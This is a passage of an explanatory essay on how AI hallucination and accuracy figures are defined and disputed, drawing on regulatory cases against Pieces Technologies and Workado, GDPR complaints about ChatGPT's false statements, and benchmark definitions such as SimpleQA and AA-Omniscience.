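Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with the company after alleging that its metrics were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, said it had stated its rate accurately, and paid no fine. It agreed to explain what such metrics mean and how it calculates them, or else to have an independent auditor assess its products.

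The explanation matters because "one in 100,000" could refer to summaries, sentences or individual claims, and because someone has to decide which hallucinations are severe. Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen items to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 sound items, the measured rate would be about 100 times the advertised one, even if the software made no errors.

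The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado concerned an ordinary classifier, a tool that labels text as written by AI or by a person. Workado advertised an accuracy of 98%, but the commission alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss if the two kinds of text are equally common. According to the complaint, Workado also claimed to have trained the tool on a wide range of material, when the underlying model was suited only to academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, bars the company from advertising its detectors' effectiveness without reliable evidence.

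A detector like this can't hallucinate, but its errors can still do harm, for instance if an employer wrongly accuses someone of submitting AI-generated work. The case also shows that a classifier's accuracy, like a chatbot's hallucination rate, depends on what it is tested on, so Workado's customers needed to know which texts the 98% figure described.

### "Accuracy" in data-protection law

"Accuracy" has yet another meaning in European data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it gives people a right to have false data corrected. This duty applies to each piece of information about each person, so a system that is right about 99.9% of people can still violate it for the remaining 0.1%.

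The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, calls the share of answers that a system gets right its "statistical accuracy", to distinguish it from the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. The regulator says a system doesn't need to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with that duty. For example, a bank may record a prediction that a customer will miss a payment, as long as the record makes clear that it is a prediction. If the customer then pays on time, the prediction was wrong, but the record is still correct because the bank did make that prediction.

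A chatbot usually states its guesses as facts. In April 2024, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the country's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date. In 2025 the group complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted murderer of two of his children. ChatGPT had included his real home town and the correct number of children in the story. A better benchmark score wouldn't resolve either complaint, and the complaints can't show how often ChatGPT gets people's details wrong.

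### Why the mistakes recur

The organizations that produce the numbers use "hallucination" for different measures, and sometimes one organization uses it for two. In OpenAI's post about SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues equate hallucination with the error rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly. By that measure, o4-mini's rate was 75%. Artificial Analysis' formula gives 99% for the same results, because o4-mini hardly ever abstained. But in the article that launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. That statement is based on the net score, so "hallucinate" there means giving a wrong answer. A journalist who read only that article could easily misunderstand the hallucination rate.

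Rankings and headlines add to the confusion because they have room for only one number. GPT-5.5 came first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and third for net score, but its hallucination rate was among the worst. All three results are correct, and readers will get a different impression depending on which one an article leads with. The EBU's press release listed its separate findings just below the headline, but many readers would have seen only the 45% figure.

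Experience with older kinds of software probably adds to the confusion. A spam filter labels every message, so its error rate is 100% minus its accuracy. People who expect the same of a chatbot will assume that its accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100%, as The Batch did. They may also expect a chatbot to have one error rate for everything it does, although that was never quite true even of classifiers, as Workado's customers found.

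### The case for treating both as one error

These distinctions may not matter much to someone who acts on a false answer. In one answer in the broadcasters' study, Gemini wrongly said that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in the UK, when the new law banned selling and supplying them. Other answers named a dead Pope as the current one or contained a made-up quotation. Only the quotation is clearly an invention, but all three errors would mislead a reader. Similarly, a patient who gets the wrong treatment is no better off if the model misread a scan than if it invented a test result.

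Users also can't easily tell one kind of error from another. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that chatbots still encourage people to assume polished answers are correct. In a BBC survey that the EBU and BBC cite, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately, and 42% said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Those people would blame the news source whether the chatbot had invented a quotation or copied an old figure.

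Some courts may take a similar view. Voss reports that a Munich court held Google liable in May 2026 for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because the court considered the statements Google's own. On that reasoning, a person harmed by a false statement doesn't need to show how the model produced it.

Fine distinctions can also help sellers more than buyers. LexisNexis could defend the claim "hallucination-free" by saying it applied only to links, and Pieces could advertise a very low hallucination rate by counting only severe ones. A single count of false or unsupported statements that reach the user would make this harder.

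The argument is stronger for deciding who should compensate someone after an error than for preventing the next one. A news assistant that names the wrong Pope needs more recent information. One that makes up quotations needs a check that the words appear in the source, and a scan classifier that misses tumours may need a lower cut-off for flagging scans or a second reader. A hospital or newsroom that had only a combined count of errors wouldn't know which of these to pay for.
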